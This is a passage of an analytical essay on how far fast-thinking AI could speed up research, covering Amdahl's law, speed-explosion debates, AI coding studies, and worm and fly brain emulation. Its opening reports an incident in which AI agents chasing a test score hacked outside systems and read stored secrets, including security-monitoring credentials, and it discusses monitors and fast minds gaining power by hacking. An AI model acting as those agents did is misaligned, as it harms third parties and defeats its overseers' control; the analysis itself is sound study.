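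AI Impacts distinguishes between speeding up the actions of AI systems, the development of new AI, the invention of other technologies such as weapons, and changes in society. The Hugging Face attack is evidence mainly about actions. In the 11 days OpenAI took to recognise the attack, a mind with a speed factor of 100 would have had three subjective years. The agents of 2026 had far less, and they spent it pursuing a test score. Agents trying to do as much damage as possible could have used the same 11 days very differently.

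AI Impacts also lists the counterargument that AI will speed up both dangers and our ability to detect and respond to them. In the car comparison, automatic braking cuts t from a second to a few hundredths of a second. In this case, software that recognised an intrusion and automatically cut off access could have stopped the agents before they reached Hugging Face's live systems. After the incident, OpenAI expanded its automated monitoring.

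This would help most with noticing, which is only one part of the reaction time. If a person still has to decide whether to shut down an important service, the response has to wait for that person. If software decides, it will sometimes shut things down by mistake, and people will have handed over another decision in order to keep control. The monitoring system also has to be out of the agents' reach. Axios says the agents read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials from its security monitoring tool.

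People can also react between one incident and the next. AI Impacts quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who wrote in 2021 that early accidents, or "warning shots", will teach people less if highly capable systems follow soon after. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had hacked real systems too, perhaps because the attack had prompted them to look again at their own tests. OpenAI had time to pause training, tighten its controls and publish an account of what went wrong. It released GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model than the GPT-5.6 generation, on 3 September, 45 days after it realised that the agents were its own.

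## A research laboratory where thinking is fast and experiments are not

Scientists spend a good deal of their time waiting. Cells grow at their own pace, chemicals take a week to arrive, and a clinical trial can last for years however quickly anyone thinks about the results. A fast mind in a laboratory would have to wait too, and Amdahl's law shows how much this matters. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl described in 1967 how little a computer gains from extra processors when part of a program can't use them, but the law applies to any job in which only one part gets faster. If that part originally takes a fraction p of the time and becomes s times as fast, the speed-up of the whole job is

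S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

In a laboratory, p is the share of project time spent thinking, and s is the thinker's speed factor.

Suppose a project takes a human team five years, with four years (80 per cent) spent thinking and one spent on experiments. A mind running at 10,000 times human speed does the thinking in three and a half hours. The experiments still take a year, so the project runs only 5 times as fast, and the mind spends nearly 10,000 subjective years waiting for results. If thinking takes up 99 per cent of the human team's time, the project runs about 99 times as fast.

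| Share of time spent thinking | Speed-up at s = 10 | At s = 100 | At s = 10,000 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 909 | 1,000 |

Unless thinking takes up almost all of a project's time, a very high speed factor is hardly better than a fairly high one. For a project that is 80 per cent thinking, Bostrom's factor of 10,000 gives an overall speed-up of 5.0, while 100, the upper end of Amodei's range, gives 4.8.

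### Activities with more and less waiting

Mathematics has a p close to 1, because a proof needs no apparatus and a computer can often check it. Much of software is similar, as the port of Bun showed, but programs also have to work in real use. Sandberg notes that the testing time needed to find a fault grows in proportion to its rarity. More testers can share the work, but each test can run only as fast as the people or physical equipment the program depends on. For example, a fault that appears once a month in a running factory takes about a month to find with one factory, or about a day with thirty.

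Drug trials have a low p. A trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years, plus the time to recruit patients. Manufacturing is slow for other reasons. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad lists generating energy, mining materials, and building equipment and plants among the things better AI would require. He accepts that people may speed these up, but finds it implausible that all of them could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

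Even simple physical actions would seem slow to a fast mind. If a robot arm takes one second to pick up a test tube, a mind running 10,000 times faster than a brain waits almost three subjective hours. Sandberg points out that the response time of many physical devices is proportional to their size, so a fast mind would do best with very small equipment. Noise also limits how fast measurements can be made. A camera that takes 10,000 times as many pictures per second collects only a ten-thousandth as much light in each one, and at high enough speeds the picture is lost in noise. Small, fast equipment might make parts of chemistry and chip design much quicker, but it would not speed up experiments that have to wait for mice to age.

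### Ever faster computers

Chalmers's speed explosion is an attempt to escape this limit by repeatedly speeding up the thinkers. The first doubling of speed takes two years, each later one takes less time, and the speed becomes infinite after four years. But somebody has to build each new generation of processors. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, a reply to Chalmers, expects factory machines to build them from the fast minds' designs, and to get faster as the designs improve.

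The result depends heavily on whether he is right about the factories. Suppose that 18 months of the first two-year doubling are thinking and six months are construction, and that construction never speeds up. The doublings then take 24 months, 15 months, 10.5 months and so on, but none can take less than six, so the computers never become infinitely fast. They are not quite 8 times as fast as at the start after four years, and about 16,000 times as fast after ten. If construction takes 18 of the original 24 months, they are only about 64 times as fast after ten years, compared with 32 times if the AIs had never sped up. A fixed delay therefore prevents a speed explosion in the strict sense, but the growth could still be alarming if the delay is short.

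Thorstad also objects, as some of Bostrom's readers did, that the easy discoveries run out. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, continued from 1971 to 2014 only because research effort grew to offset an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity. That fall was spread over about 21 doublings, so each doubling needed only about 14 per cent more research than the one before. In Chalmers's example, the researchers' speed doubles each time, so if the research needed also rises by 14 per cent with each doubling, the whole series takes about four years and eight months instead of four years.

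By itself, this rate of decline would barely delay the explosion. But the calculation favors Chalmers because it treats research as only thinking, when the chip industry also spent vast amounts on equipment. Moore's law is also about the number of transistors, and more transistors don't necessarily let a computer finish a long chain of steps sooner. Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is stronger, since a single slow process is enough to hold back the rest. He gives the example of an algorithm in which nine-tenths of the component processes can speed up and the others can't, so the whole algorithm can get at most ten times faster.

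### Faster or cleverer

Hutter, like Chalmers, distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. To show the difference, he imagines a virtual world whose inhabitants run on ever faster computers. If their surroundings speed up at the same rate, they become faster but no more intelligent, and the only change they notice is that the world outside seems to slow down.

If only the inhabitant speeds up, less new information arrives for each hour of thought, as when a fast researcher waits for a slow experiment. Hutter thinks the extra reflection should lead to better decisions, but suspects that anyone can do only so much with limited information. In noughts and crosses, for example, a player who already knows the perfect strategy gains nothing from more time. Like Bengio, Hutter considers the possibility that intelligence in general has an upper limit, but he doubts that humans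 are close to it.

Cleverer researchers might need fewer experiments, so an intelligence explosion could ease the bottleneck in a way that a speed explosion could not. Chalmers bases his argument for an intelligence explosion on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. On this thesis, a generation 10 per cent more intelligent than the last can design a successor at least 10 per cent more intelligent again. As evidence, he notes that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance.

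Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the same relation would hold through many rounds of improvement. He also thinks Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. Growth that looks unstoppable often levels off. For example, a well-known model from 1960 predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

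Thorstad makes a similar criticism of Bostrom, who expects a series of quick improvements after the first brain emulation. Programmers might simplify the emulation's model of neurons so that it runs faster, or emulate more people. Thorstad finds this plausible but sees no reason to think the improvements would continue long enough to produce a superintelligence. Bostrom concedes that they may soon bring diminishing returns.

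Thorstad cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, exponential increases in computing power produced only linear improvements in performance. If thinking time works the same way, with each doubling adding the same amount of skill, a speed factor of 10,000 adds about 13 such steps. In chess, that might be enough to beat anyone. It is harder to say how much it would help in biology or politics, where skill has no agreed scale and more thought can't replace a missing fact.

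### Slow institutions

Sandberg uses the term "time compression" for a reduction in the time a computation takes. He is concerned with two gaps it can open. A "cybernetic gap" is a difference in speed between a machine and whoever is supposed to control it, and an "ethical gap" is one between the machine and the people who have to decide what it should aim for. Faster monitoring software can help close a cybernetic gap, but it doesn't speed up a parliament's debate about what the software should prevent.

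Governments are slow partly by design. Sandberg describes a layered system in which constitutions change more slowly than laws, and laws more slowly than policies, so that each layer can observe and correct the faster ones. This breaks down if one layer gets too far ahead. He suggests this may have contributed to the financial crisis, because regulators did not understand the new financial products or their implications. He also compares large organisations to empires, which can't survive if a rebellious province can raise an army before soldiers arrive from the capital. Empires usually cope by giving local governors the power to act, and a government facing fast AI might likewise have to let officials or software act without asking first.

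People already use automatic rules where they would be too slow to act themselves. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too far, but Sandberg warns that these catch only the events their designers foresaw and may create a false sense of security. Some decisions also need time for moral or diplomatic reasons. A nuclear missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, just long enough for a telephone call between the two governments, but only about five minutes between Islamabad and Delhi.

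Safety reviews, permits and drug approvals are all part of 1 − p, but unlike experiments, they mainly slow laboratories that obey the law. A laboratory that hides its work can avoid much of this delay, but it still has to wait for cells to grow. Sandberg thinks governments could impose speed limits, such as delays on stock trades. Such limits would help only if the authorities could detect violations before they caused serious harm.

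### Programmers with AI tools in 2026

Software should be one of the best places to find large gains from fast AI, because so much of the work happens on a computer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. The officer measured output by merged pull requests per engineer each month. A pull request is a set of changes to a program that a developer submits for colleagues to check before it is added to the product.

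He and colleagues had records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from an average of 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. To estimate how much of this AI caused, they compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI tools, relative to other developers at the company whose AI use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI tools raised output to 1.46 times its previous level. Two other methods gave smaller increases, one of which was not statistically significant, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The company put no limit on AI spending and had many new projects, and He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry.

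Work piled up at the review stage. The company's number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Software took over much of the checking. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure would miss slower damage. Other companies seem to be responding similarly. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79 per cent of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews, and its interviews suggest that the growing volume of code may have pushed them to do so.

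In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work further, from lines of code to published software. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code, and matched each new user of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. With all three generations of tools they studied, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180 per cent, projects by 50 per cent and releases by only 30 per cent. More new apps appeared on four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise.

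Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which the output of each stage feeds into the next. If AI multiplies output at one stage by A, output at the next stage rises by a factor of

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is how heavily the next stage relies on what it receives, on a scale from 0 to 1, and σ is how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of human effort. When σ is 0.5, this formula is exactly Amdahl's law, with θ in place of p and A in place of s. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25. At that value, with θ at 0.8, even an unlimited supply of code would multiply output at the next stage by only 1.7, compared with 5 under Amdahl's law. One reason for the difference is that the model keeps the human effort at each later stage fixed, whereas under Amdahl's law, in effect, a programmer who finishes writing early can start reviewing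 early. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that real developers would shift their effort in this way.

Both studies measure people working with AI, so they provide little evidence about a laboratory run entirely by fast minds. The main bottleneck in both was human attention, which a company can do without if it accepts the risk. The company in He and colleagues' study had already begun to let software approve some changes by itself. As AI takes over the later stages, the gains in releases could catch up with the gains in code, although customers would still have to find the new programs and want them.

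### Feedback in AI research

AI research might suit a fast mind especially well, since its experiments are computations and its results can make the next researcher better. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this loop would accelerate progress without more people or computers. They measure algorithmic efficiency by how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. On one measure, the training time needed to match the language model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

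Two things determine whether the loop sustains itself. Past discoveries can make new ones easier or harder to find, and more efficient algorithms can produce more capable AI, which then finds further improvements. Cunningham and colleagues express each as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 per cent change in another. If A is algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ is the rate at which it improves and C is the capability of AI, progress accelerates by itself when

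ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

The first term is the direct effect of past discoveries, and the product is the effect they have by making AI more capable. For example, if the first term were 0.4 and the product 0.5, the total would be 0.9. Progress would continue, but its growth rate would fall unless people added more researchers or computers.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many AI tests into one score. Cunningham and colleagues calculate from the available data that acceleration would sustain itself only if each extra point on the index raised AI research productivity by at least 15 per cent. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9 per cent since coding agents arrived. They believe this figure has been rising and don't rule out that it will soon pass the threshold. The estimate relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, but engineers can write code much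 faster without making discoveries much faster, as the figures for releases suggest.

The loop also has bottlenecks. Researchers who think 10,000 times as fast still have to wait for training runs, and a run that occupies a company's computers for three months would feel to them like 2,500 years. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI may lack the "taste" to choose good research questions, and that data may run short. If more capable AI can do little to make up for a shortage of computing power for experiments, the supply of chips will limit progress however fast the researchers think.

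Fast progress does not prove that the feedback loop has become self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder, much as epidemiologists ask how many people each infected person infects. If the ratio of the two is above 1, small improvements grow from one generation of AI to the next. The ratio could pass 1 before anyone noticed an acceleration. Progress could also be rapid while the ratio stayed below 1, for example because companies were buying more computers.

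### Better experiments, simulations and borrowed hands

Amdahl's law treats the experiments as fixed, but a fast mind could use some of its extra thinking time to reduce their number. In the five-year project, the year of experiments might consist of twenty trials, half of which only show that an idea was bad. A mind with centuries to prepare could study every published result, predict most of the failures and run only ten trials. The project would then be 10 times as fast instead of 5. If it needed only two trials, it would be almost 50 times as fast. Reducing the number of experiments would therefore speed up the project far more than raising the speed factor from 10,000 to a million, which would change almost nothing. Nobody knows how many experiments a mind of ordinary human ability could avoid this way. Human scientists already try to choose good experiments, and many of their failures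 come from facts that no one could have known in advance.

Simulation is another way to avoid waiting. It works well where people already know the relevant laws and have enough computing power, as with the flow of air over a wing. It is less useful for discovering laws, because a simulation contains only what its programmers put into it. Hutter makes this point about the inhabitants of his virtual world, who would find many things easier than we do but might be unable to discover new physics. A simulation also has to run faster than the real process to save time, and modelling a whole patient in enough detail to replace a drug trial would take an enormous amount of computation.

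A fast mind could also pay a hundred laboratories to run a hundred experiments at once, and have all the results in the time that one experiment takes. This would remove most of the delay if the experiments were independent, but would not help if each depended on the result of the last. Hiring so many laboratories would also be easier to notice, and suppliers, safety officers and banks might ask what the work was for.

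Gaining power may not require new science. Hacking, trading and persuasion use existing technology, and the first two can happen almost entirely on computers. A small speed advantage can matter a great deal in these contests. Sandberg cites claims that being a millisecond faster than other traders is worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, because the fastest trader takes most of the profit. He also points out that the order of events can matter more than how long they take, as when someone invents a weapon before anyone has a defence against it. A fivefold speed-up could be enough to finish first. But the designer still has to get the weapon made, and factories work no faster for one side than for the other.

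## The worm: 302 neurons mapped and still not emulated

Research on brain emulation also has to wait for experiments. The clearest example is *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm one millimetre long with only 302 neurons. Biologists published its connectome, the wiring diagram of its nervous system, in 1986. Forty years later, nobody has a computer model that behaves like the animal in more than a few respects, which suggests that emulation requires more than a wiring diagram.

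The worm uses its 302 neurons to crawl forwards and backwards, follow chemicals to food, seek its preferred temperature and sleep. It also learns, for example to approach a smell it has encountered with food, so a faithful emulation would have to learn too.

John White and colleagues took about 15 years to make the 1986 map. They cut worms into very thin slices, photographed them with an electron microscope and traced each neuron from print to print with coloured pens, because their computer, which had 64 kilobytes of memory, wasn't powerful enough. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections to muscles and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that the map combined parts of five worms, including a larva and a male, so it did not describe any particular animal. It also had a major gap in the nerve cord along the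 belly, which *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2009) addressed with new images. Researchers have since mapped about ten individual worms, so an incomplete map is no longer a good explanation for why no one has emulated the worm.

### OpenWorm and BAAIWorm

OpenWorm is a volunteer project that set out in 2011 to build a detailed simulation of the whole animal. *OpenWorm* (Sarma, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes how it works. The modellers set the electrical activity of some neurons by hand. A program called c302 then calculates how the muscles respond, and a second program, Sibernetic, converts the muscle activity into forces that bend and move a virtual body in fluid or gel. The modellers can compare its movements with films of real worms.

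This version of OpenWorm could move in basic ways, but signals ran only from the neurons to the body, so the virtual worm had no sense of touch. Its crawling is also weak evidence about the brain, because the modellers supplied the activity that started it. Sarma and colleagues wrote that the level of detail was still "inadequate for biological research". They next aimed to reproduce how a worm backs away when someone taps its dish, which requires sensation as well as movement.

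*Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*, from the National Biomedical Imaging Center, announced BAAIWorm in December 2024. BAAIWorm builds on OpenWorm and adds the missing feedback. The virtual worm senses a chemical, its neurons respond, 96 muscles move the body, and the movement changes what the worm senses next. It zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real worm does.

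BAAIWorm has detailed models of 136 neurons, with 14 types of ion channel, the pores that let electric charge into and out of a cell. Ma's team checked the models of five neurons against recordings of real cells and modelled the rest by grouping neurons with similar functions. They then adjusted the model's synapses until the correlations between neurons resembled those in living worms. The 136 neurons are 45 per cent of the worm's total, half the share that Zanichelli and colleagues require before they call a model "whole brain". Including every neuron isn't enough. The model in *Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning* uses the complete connectome, and its main achievements are also in locomotion.

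Neither OpenWorm nor BAAIWorm learns. BAAIWorm's synapses stay fixed, however often the worm finds food. Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, calls both models' behaviour "limited and often inaccurate", and Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, write that researchers have only recently begun to simulate the worm's whole brain, imperfectly and for a few behaviours. Work on the models and tools continues. OpenWorm has released a major update of its two programs, and *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) treats c302 as especially relevant to running the worm's circuits on a specialised chip.

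### What the wiring diagram leaves out

To model the worm, researchers need to know what each synapse does as well as where it is. Whether a synapse excites or inhibits the receiving neuron depends on the chemical that crosses it and the receptors that detect that chemical, but different receptors look alike under an electron microscope. Researchers have estimated each synapse's strength from the number of slices it spans, but a large synapse may still have a weak effect.

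The electrical behaviour of each cell is missing too. In many of the worm's neurons, the voltage rises and falls gradually instead of spiking, depending on the cell's ion channels. To measure this directly, a researcher has to cut through the worm's tough skin and attach a fine glass electrode to a single cell. OpenWorm's modellers found such measurements for only a small minority of the worm's channels and had to borrow values from similar channels in other animals. *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (Haspel, Baker and colleagues, 2023) quotes two neuroscientists who thought that without this kind of information nobody could work out "the dynamics of even two neurons" from a wiring diagram.

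Neurons also signal outside the wiring by releasing neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that can affect any cell with the right receptor, whether or not a synapse joins the two. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, and researchers have matched peptides to receptors in 461 pairs. *Molecular topography of an entire nervous system* (Taylor, Santpere and colleagues, 2021) measured gene activity in all 118 classes of the worm's neurons and found that each has its own combination of peptide and receptor genes. Some peptides act within seconds and others over hours. When Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed the field in 2025, no simulation of the worm included neuropeptides.

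The connectome also leaves out plasticity. It records the synapses an animal had when it died, but not the rules by which they would have changed if it had lived.

Electron microscopy can't fill these gaps because it requires a dead worm, chemically fixed and sliced, in which no current flows and no peptide moves. Expansion microscopy, a newer method, swells the tissue so that fine detail is visible under an ordinary microscope. It can be used to label particular molecules as well as show the wiring, which could help with receptors and channels, although the worm's skin tends to keep the labels out. Researchers would still have to work out what the labelled molecules do in a living cell.

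### Why recording alone is not enough

Researchers can watch neurons in a living worm by giving them a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, a sign of activity. It might seem that enough hours of this would reveal how the neurons affect one another. But suppose that neuron C receives signals from neurons A and B, and that its activity is

c = w_A a + w_B b

where a and b are the activities of A and B, and w_A and w_B are the strengths of their connections to C. A negative strength means that the connection inhibits. If A and B always rise and fall together, then a = b and

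c = (w_A + w_B) a

The recordings give only the sum of the two strengths. If the sum is 2, strengths of 1 and 1 fit perfectly, and so do 3 and −1, although B excites C in the first model and inhibits it in the second. Another thousand hours of the same recording would not tell the models apart, but activating A alone would, because C's activity rises three times as much in the second model.

BAAIWorm could have the right correlations for the wrong reasons, because its makers fitted the synapses to correlations and did not strictly require each one to match the chemical that the real neuron uses. Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without modelling the biology at all. The networks predicted activity for up to about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that predicting 180 time steps, or about two minutes, would take recordings from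 roughly 8,400 worms. Even then the result would be a simulation and not an emulation, because good predictions don't establish which neuron drives which.

Perturbation experiments intervene in neural activity. In optogenetics, for example, researchers give a neuron a light-sensitive protein so that they can activate or silence it with a flash. *Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans* (2022) reports the largest use of this method in the worm so far. Researchers activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, partly because of chemical signals outside the synapses. Andrew Leifer, whose laboratory worked on the atlas, told the Simons Foundation (2022) that biologists had known the worm's anatomy for decades but could only now measure its function at the scale of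 the whole brain.

### Responses in milliseconds and changes over days

A model of the worm has to reproduce how neurons respond to a signal, often within milliseconds, and how synapses change over hours and days. Neuroscientists understand the fast responses fairly well in general. They have had equations since the 1950s that calculate a cell's voltage from the currents through its ion channels, and the main thing missing is the right numbers for each cell. Short experiments can supply these numbers because a researcher can repeat them many times. For example, one flash every 30 seconds gives 120 responses in an hour.

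The instruments are still too slow to capture the fastest events. Atanas and colleagues recorded about 150 head neurons in freely moving worms, but took only 1.7 readings a second, so they missed anything that lasted a few milliseconds. Sensors that respond directly to voltage are much faster, but their signals are faint and they have so far worked only on small parts of the worm.

Slow changes are harder to measure because a microscope sharp enough to show a synapse in full detail requires dead tissue. Nobody can photograph the same synapse in that detail before and after a worm learns something. Researchers can compare trained worms with untrained ones, but as many as 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, so it is hard to tell which differences came from learning.

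A worm lives for only about two weeks, so an experiment that takes a day can run at most 14 times in one animal. Researchers can also image a worm for only a few hours in total without seriously harming it. Slow changes also depend on which genes a cell switches on and which proteins it makes, which the equations for fast responses don't include.

An emulation with accurate fast responses and fixed synapses might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. But it could not form lasting memories, which the argument about fast minds depends on. Bostrom's emulation can write a thesis in an afternoon only if it remembers in its fourth subjective year what it read in the first.

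### Plans to stimulate every neuron

Haspel and colleagues propose to activate every neuron in the worm, alone and in combination, while recording all the others. They would use the responses to work out each neuron's input-output function, which predicts its activity from the animal's state and the activity of the cells that affect it. They would then join the functions into one model, connect it to a virtual body, and test whether it behaves like a worm under a range of conditions. They compare this to simulating a microprocessor from the known behaviour of its transistors.

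The worm suits this plan because it is transparent and because the same neurons recur in every animal, so researchers can pool results from many worms. A strain called NeuroPAL colours the neurons so researchers can tell them apart, and another, TWISP, has both the light-sensitive protein and the glowing one in every neuron. The main difficulty is the number of combinations, since 302 neurons form 45,451 pairs. At 30 seconds each, testing every pair once would take 379 hours, and ten repetitions would take about 3,800 hours and perhaps a thousand worms. The 4.5 million possible groups of three are far too many to test, so the researchers would have to assume that most groups behave predictably. Repeating everything in hungry, sleepy and well-fed worms would multiply the work again.

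Zanichelli and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that the proposal would need thousands of hours of experiments but that its backers had published no detailed figures or funding plan. At that time no large set of recordings covered 90 per cent of the worm's neurons, and the best covered about half. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* sets out an extended plan, in which researchers would stimulate and record a worm's neurons and then map the same animal's wiring and molecules. Existing data on activity, wiring and molecules come from different worms, which makes the data hard to combine.

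The aim was still unmet in 2026. The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, which was online that September, quotes Davy Deng, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He takes the failure to emulate the worm as proof that a wiring diagram alone doesn't hold enough information, and wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves. These plans deal mainly with fast responses. Mapping a worm's molecules after recording its activity may give clues about plasticity, but it shows each synapse at only one moment.

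### Too little money or too little knowledge

Sceptics doubt that anyone can emulate a larger brain, because forty years with the worm's wiring diagram have not produced a convincing digital worm. Schons attributes this partly to limited funding, and considers OpenWorm and BAAIWorm remarkable given how little they cost. In 2018 OpenWorm had more than 90 contributors in 16 countries but no central funding, and volunteers worked on whatever interested them. Stephen Larson, who led the project for many years, has called for a dedicated institute because no single laboratory has all the necessary skills.

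Lack of money explains some of the delay, but modellers have faced the same shortage of measurements for twenty years. A Japanese team that simulated the worm's movements in 2005 used machine learning to estimate the values it lacked. OpenWorm borrowed values from other animals, and BAAIWorm fitted them. More programmers would not have helped much, and neither would faster computers, since an ordinary computer can run a model of the worm. A rich sponsor could not have bought the measurements in the 1990s, because researchers first used optogenetics in the worm in 2005 and recorded most of its brain at once only in the following decade.

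Since then, money has probably become the main obstacle to understanding the fast responses, because the tools exist and the remaining experiments are numerous but repetitive. But nobody has a method for following the slow changes in a worm's synapses in full detail as it learns, so a larger budget would first have to pay for inventing one. Haspel and colleagues also list unanswered basic questions, such as whether events lasting milliseconds matter and how finely a model must divide each cell. A funded project might answer these quickly, or it might find that the model needs far more detail than expected.

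Both explanations make emulation hard to date. Anyone who used the growth of computing power in 1986 to forecast a digital worm would have expected it decades too early. It would also be wrong to treat forty years as the normal time between a map and an emulation, since for much of that period nobody could make the necessary measurements. The worm may be unusually hard to emulate for its size, because it relies so heavily on gradual voltages and on chemical signals outside its wiring. Fruit flies have several hundred times as many neurons, yet models based largely on their wiring have already predicted how some of their circuits respond.

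## The fruit fly: a complete wiring diagram and a virtual body

A fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons, enough to navigate over long distances, interact with other flies and form long-term memories. In October 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of a whole adult fly brain and, on the same day, a computer model built from it. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems attached such a model to a virtual body and called the result a copy of a biological brain, a description many neuroscientists disputed.

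### How FlyWire made the map

The connectome came from FlyWire, an online community of fly laboratories, professional tracers and volunteers. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) describes the work. Another group had already sliced and imaged one female's brain, much as White's group did with the worm, and released the images to the public. FlyWire realigned the images, and software traced each neuron from section to section. People then corrected the software's mistakes, which took about 33 person-years. Laboratories started with the neurons they wanted to study, and teams at Princeton and Cambridge corrected most of the rest.

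The finished map has 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million chemical synapses. When proofreaders checked 826 of the neurons again, the old and new versions agreed to 99.2 per cent by volume.

The map is less complete for synapses than for neurons. Software found about 130 million synapses, but a synapse can join two neurons on the map only if both its ends belong to reconstructed cells. FlyWire attached 93.7 per cent of the sending ends but only 44.7 per cent of the receiving ends, most of which are on fine twigs that are tedious to trace. Multiplying these shares gives 42 per cent, or the 54.5 million synapses in the map. The missing synapses matter less for strong connections, which consist of many synapses and are hard to overlook. Dorkenwald and colleagues ignore connections with fewer than five synapses. The images were also too coarse to show electrical synapses.

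The strong connections and the number of cells of each type in FlyWire's map largely match those in an earlier map of part of another fly's brain, so researchers can use FlyWire's map to study flies in general. An important exception is the mushroom body, which flies need to learn and remember smells, because its main neurons vary a good deal between individuals.

### A model with one adjustable number

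Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the map into a model that runs. They gave every neuron the same simple rules. Neuron i has a voltage v and a current level of input g, which change as follows:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

The voltage moves towards a level set by the input, and the input itself fades. When v reaches a threshold, the neuron spikes, returns to rest and stays silent for 2.2 milliseconds. Each spike from another neuron j changes g, after a short delay, by

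w = 0.275 mV × (number of synapses from j to i) × (+1 or −1)

The resting voltage is −52 mV, the threshold is −45 mV, T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5 milliseconds. With these values, a single spike raises the voltage of a resting neuron by at most 16 per cent of w, about nine milliseconds after it arrives. A single spike would have to arrive through about 162 synapses to raise the voltage by the 7 mV needed to reach the threshold. Most connections have fewer than ten synapses, so a neuron usually fires only when many inputs arrive close together.

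The sign of each connection depends on the sending neuron's transmitter, which other software predicts from the images. Shiu and colleagues treat neurons that release GABA or glutamate as inhibitory and all others as excitatory. Glutamate can do either in flies. If they treat glutamate as excitatory instead, bitter tastes no longer suppress feeding in the model.

The researchers took every value from earlier studies except the strength of each synapse. They set this to 0.275 mV so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive a feeding motor neuron to about 80 per cent of its maximum. Raising or lowering it by 30 per cent made the model's predictions only slightly less accurate.

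The model has 127,400 neurons because it uses an earlier version of the map. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* explains that most of the neurons missing from that version are light-sensing cells in the eyes. Simulating one second of fly time takes about five minutes on a single processor thread, so the model runs at about 1/300 of real-time speed.

### Simulated sugar and simulated touch

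No neurons in the model fire until someone stimulates some of them. To imitate the taste of sugar, Shiu and colleagues made the sugar-sensing neurons fire at rates from 10 to 200 times a second and recorded which other neurons became active. At the lowest rate 45 neurons responded, and at the highest 455. The most useful output was a motor neuron called MN9, which lifts the base of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, when the fly starts to eat.

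They then silenced the responding neurons one at a time to see which ones MN9 depended on, and compared the results with living flies. Earlier experiments had found ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can make a fly extend its proboscis. The model correctly predicted that all ten respond, and that eight of them can activate MN9. To check that the wiring was responsible, the team shuffled the connection strengths at random. Sugar activated MN9 in every run with the real wiring but in only one of 100 shuffled versions.

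The model also made two new predictions about a little-studied group of taste neurons, which researchers had thought attracted flies to food. In the model, these neurons inhibited MN9, though not enough to block the response to very strong sugar. Both predictions proved correct when the team activated the neurons with light in living flies.

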